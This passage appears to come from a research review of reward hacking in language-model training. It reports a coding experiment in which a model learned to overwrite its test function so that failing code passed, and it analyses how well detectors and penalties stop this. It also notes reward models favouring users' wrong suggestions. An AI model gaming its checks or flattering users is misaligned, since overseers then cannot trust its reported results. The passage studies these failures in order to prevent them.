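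No published experiment appears to measure whether the penalty stops uniform hedging before it stops useful learning. The nearest result is Che and colleagues' calculation of the KL divergence between a model that always refuses and its starting point. A direct test would train the same starting model at several values of β, using a reward that uniform hedging can exploit. It would record accuracy, resolution and KL divergence, with the divergence measured separately for confidence tokens and reasoning tokens.

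## Do penalties aimed at one exploited feature work?

The KL penalty limits every change to the model, whereas an anti-hedging penalty lowers the reward when one visible feature appears. Developers have used similar penalties against long answers and test tampering, and have tried to remove single biases from reward models. These measures have worked best when a detector could recognise the exploit itself and legitimate work never resembled it. When the feature was sometimes useful, the measures usually reduced it but often made something else worse.

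### Long answers

Reward models trained on human preferences tend to give longer answers higher scores, so models trained with them become wordy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews the remedies, many of which date from 2023 and 2024. Some subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each token. ODIN (2024) instead has the reward model score length and quality separately, so that training can use the quality score alone.

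Attempts to remove a reward model's bias toward long answers can overshoot. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one that was either short (171 words) or padded (477 words). An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, did worse when the correct answer was padded.

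Lamparth and colleagues measured how a length penalty affects confidence. They trained Llama-3.2-3B against a reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
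| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, where correcting one bias pushes the model towards another. They say this was predictable, because penalising length discourages hedging and reward models already score confident answers higher. The evidence of damage is stronger than the evidence of a new exploit, though. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, and shorter answers may have left the model less room to reason.

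A simplified model from the same work shows when a charge on one feature moves another. Suppose the starting model's answers vary along several features, such as length, confidence and true quality. Each feature is normally distributed with variance 1, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. With a KL penalty of strength β, a charge of μ per unit of length changes the average of any other feature by

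−(μ/β) × (that feature's correlation with length).

A length penalty makes answers sound more confident if shorter answers tend to sound more confident, and lowers quality if longer answers tend to be better. These correlations must hold among different answers to the same question, because training can change only the answers.

Sadi and colleagues found that models hedge their wrong answers about twice as often as their right ones. If this is because models both hedge more and make more errors on hard questions, a penalty on hedging removes the hedges without reducing the errors.

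The side effects of a penalty are hard to foresee. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, which suggests that a length penalty could encourage sycophancy. But the length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy in their training runs.

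Most published tests would miss effects like these. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on correcting biases, and none reported enough to show that the correction had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show this, because the outcome depends on which answers the starting model tends to give. To find out, a developer has to optimise the model against the corrected reward and then measure several features of its answers.

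### Hard problems that need long answers

The extra length may be necessary for a reasoning model to solve the problem. *The Halt Vector* (2026) reports that correct solutions averaged about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 minus 0.0001 per token and a wrong answer earns 0. On a hard problem, a 7,365-token solution with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.16 on average, while a 1,000-token guess with a 20% chance earns 0.18. On an easy problem, a 2,342-token solution with a 95% chance earns 0.73, while a 1,000-token guess with a 70% chance earns 0.63. The same penalty therefore favours guessing on the hard problem and reasoning on the easy one.

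*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang et al., 2026) identifies a further problem with this reward in GRPO. Wrong answers get a reward of 0 whatever their length, so they count as zero tokens in the average length against which training compares each correct answer. If two of eight answers are right and both take 4,000 tokens, that average is 1,000. Training then penalizes each correct answer for 3,000 excess tokens, although they are the same length.

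Their remedy compares correct answers only with each other and multiplies the penalty by the share of sampled answers that were right, so it nearly vanishes on hard problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) weakens its penalty in a similar way. Peng and colleagues report these results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (AIME 2025):

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
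|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| No length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Fixed penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Scaled penalty | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

Peng and colleagues expected a fixed penalty to be too harsh on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones, but it did the most harm on the easy set, where it shortened answers by three-quarters, compared with only about a sixth on the competition problems. A fixed penalty can evidently remove useful work wherever the model can easily shorten its answers. On a second model, the fixed penalty lowered AIME accuracy from 31.1% to 27.5%, and the scaled penalty still lowered it to 29.8%.

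Other comparisons between fixed and adaptive penalties have mixed results. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with a fixed penalty on each reasoning step scored 25.2% on AIME 2024, below the untrained model's 26.7%, while one trained with an adaptive penalty scored 34.0%. But the fixed penalty also produced much shorter answers (3,264 tokens against 4,915), so it may simply have been too strong. In *The Halt Vector*, separate length limits for each problem shortened the reasoning by at most 4.5%, while a single penalty shortened it by 5.9%.

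In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) doubt that the penalty should depend on difficulty at all. In the Qwen3 models they tested, length mattered mainly on problems the model solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. On harder problems, extra tokens hardly helped. They also found that rewarding short answers can backfire. Qwen3-4B's answers first became shorter, then grew again, mostly because its wrong answers became longer. They suspect that the pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution.

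Their own method splits the sampled answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, and rewards the length of whichever half was more accurate. It beat plain GRPO by up to four percentage points. But the signal is noisy. With eight samples that each have a 50% chance of being right, the two halves will differ in accuracy 73% of the time even if length has no effect.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that lost accuracy comes from the training algorithm rather than the length penalty. They used the simplest penalty, a reward of zero for any answer over a length limit, and made three changes to the training. They normalised rewards across the whole batch instead of within each question's group, raised the upper limit on updates, and skipped questions on which every sampled answer earned the same reward. Answers became more than 70% shorter with no loss of accuracy.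 With these changes in place, more elaborate penalties only adjusted the trade-off between length and accuracy.

This is the best evidence that a penalty on one feature can succeed even when the feature is sometimes useful. It also fits the abstention experiments, where normalising within groups made the size of the penalty for wrong answers irrelevant. A developer whose anti-hedging penalty fails should therefore check the algorithm before abandoning the penalty. But length may be a favourable case, because many of the tokens are unnecessary. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that shorter answers are more often correct, in models with and without reasoning training. And when Liu and colleagues used a smaller dataset, accuracy fell on some tasks until they merged the trained model's weights with the original's.

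### Biases inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model instead of adding a penalty. To correct its bias against answers that express doubt, they take pairs of answers that are identical except that one begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They average the difference in the reward model's internal activations across these pairs, which gives a direction, and remove that direction from the activations before the model computes a reward.

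Before the correction, all five reward models scored a plain wrong answer higher than the same answer with a hedge. Adding a hedge to the correct answer also lowered their accuracy at identifying it by an average of 22.6%. After the correction, they scored plain answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't.

Overconfidence is therefore treatable, as are biases about length and the position of an answer in a list. Sycophancy and a preference for the writing styles of particular language models are resistant to treatment. On questions they got right unaided, the reward models favored a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this sycophancy without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or making some other trade-off.

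The correction for overconfidence needs careful dosing. Fein and colleagues asked which label each reward model preferred on an answer (low, medium or high confidence) and how well that preference tracked correctness. These are the correlations for the three largest models:

| Reward model | Uncorrected | Half strength | Full strength | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
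| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Removing the direction at full strength doubled the correlation for one model but cut it by more than half for the other two, probably because in these better-calibrated models the direction also carries information about whether an answer is right. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected rewards, so it is unknown whether doing so would reduce overconfidence.

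### Overwriting the tests

The clearest success comes from coding experiments published in December 2025. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems and rewarded it when its code passed a test function. A flaw let the model's code replace that function with one that always passed. Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps, 79% of its answers exploited the flaw and failed the real tests.

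The researchers then flagged cheating answers with various detectors and either subtracted a penalty as large as the reward for a correct answer or left the flagged answers out of the update. With a perfect detector, the penalty reduced cheating to about 0% and exclusion reduced it to 0.9%. Both models also solved more problems than a model trained without the flaw. Exclusion was slightly weaker because it did not discourage correct solutions that also overwrote the tests, and these kept becoming more common.

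With imperfect detectors, the results varied between runs. A detector with 90% accuracy left an average cheating rate of 15% under the penalty, because one run in three learned the exploit, while a probe with 80% accuracy kept the rate at 0%. A language-model judge was right about half the time during training but caught roughly 85–95% of the cheating. Penalizing the answers it flagged still gave some protection, but when those answers were only excluded, two of three runs learned to cheat. The judge's false alarms also made the models noticeably worse at programming. Asking for the exploit in the training prompt and dropping the request afterwards, which requires no detector, gave modest and inconsistent protection.

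The run that failed at 90% accuracy shows how large a penalty has to be. A well-formatted answer earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests earned 3 more. Cheating therefore earned 0.5 when the detector caught it and 3.5 when it didn't, for an average of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. In general, if an exploit gains g points and the detector catches it with probability d, the penalty must exceed g/d, which here is 3.33. A larger penalty also takes more points from honest answers that are wrongly flagged. If the detector flags 10% of honest answers, a penalty of 3.33 lowers their average score by 0.33 points.

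A penalty on what a detector sees can also leave the behaviour in place in a less visible form.

### How hedging compares

A program can count hedging phrases almost perfectly, but the count is a poor measure of indiscriminate hedging. Such hedging is a pattern across many answers, so a single "possibly" can't reveal it, whereas code that replaces the test function is cheating in itself. A phrase list also misses vague wording, so a penalty based on the list can't deter it.

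Hedges are also often justified, so a penalty on hedging phrases would lower the score of answers with justified doubt even if it counted the phrases perfectly. A penalty for replacing the tests avoids this problem if its detector is perfect, because no honest solution needs to replace them. Hedging is more like length, where the successful methods left the model enough room for the reasoning it needed.

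Closing an exploit helps most when the remaining way to earn reward is the behaviour the designer wants. The programming model could learn to solve the problems once cheating no longer earned reward. But a model penalised for hedging about something it can't know can't learn to get the answer right instead. It can easily learn to leave the claim out, word it vaguely or state it as fact. This may be why the penalty in *ClaimDiff-RL* halved the number of hedging phrases without clearly improving the captions.

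An adaptive penalty would help preserve justified hedges. In the earlier caption example, where a plain statement has an expected loss of 1 − p, a flat hedging penalty above 0.5 stops the model from hedging even-chance claims. If the penalty is instead μ × p, much as Peng and colleagues scale their length penalty by the success rate, the model hedges whenever p is below 1/(1 + μ). For any μ between about 0.05 and 1, it hedges an even-chance claim but states a claim with p = 0.95 outright. However, the designer needs an estimate of p for every claim, not just for every question.

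Some safeguards used with length penalties don't carry over to hedging penalties. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method that switches the length penalty off when accuracy in a batch falls. That check wouldn't work for hedging, because a model can drop every hedge, justified or not, without its answers becoming less accurate. A safeguard for hedging would have to measure whether hedges still separate right answers from wrong ones.

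### Changing the reward instead

Critics of added penalties argue that a model that exploits its reward has found the behaviour that the reward scores highest. In their view, a penalty makes that behaviour harder to reach but still leaves it with the highest score, so a model that is more capable or trained for longer may reach it anyway. They think the designer should instead change the reward until the desired behaviour scores highest.

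That advice depends on the quality of the new reward. Subtracting a length term from a reward model's score changes the reward, but it is mathematically the same as a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that fits a curve to the relation between reward and length and removes the fitted trend. Across all answers, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and among those, all four recent reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction. In three of them, the length bias was stronger than before.

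A penalty can also accurately reflect a developer's preferences. Generating tokens takes money and time, so a small penalty per token reflects something the developer wants. Hedges also take a little of the reader's attention, which could justify a small μ. But most of the harm from a needless hedge comes from withholding what the model knows, and a flat penalty per phrase doesn't measure that.

When a model states its confidence as a number, designers can use a better reward that combines correctness with the Brier score, so a penalty is mostly unnecessary. Free text, such as captions and long answers, has no equally good alternative, because someone still has to judge what each hedge conveys and whether the evidence supports it. A limited penalty may be the best option there.

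Designers can also give the model an honest alternative to the exploit. If a programming task is impossible because a file is missing, cheating is the only way to earn reward unless designers also reward reporting the missing file. Rewarding every such report would encourage false ones, just as rewarding every refusal encourages blanket refusal, so the report must include evidence a checker can verify. *Abstain-R1* applies this idea to abstention by giving most of the reward for a refusal only if the model names what is missing.
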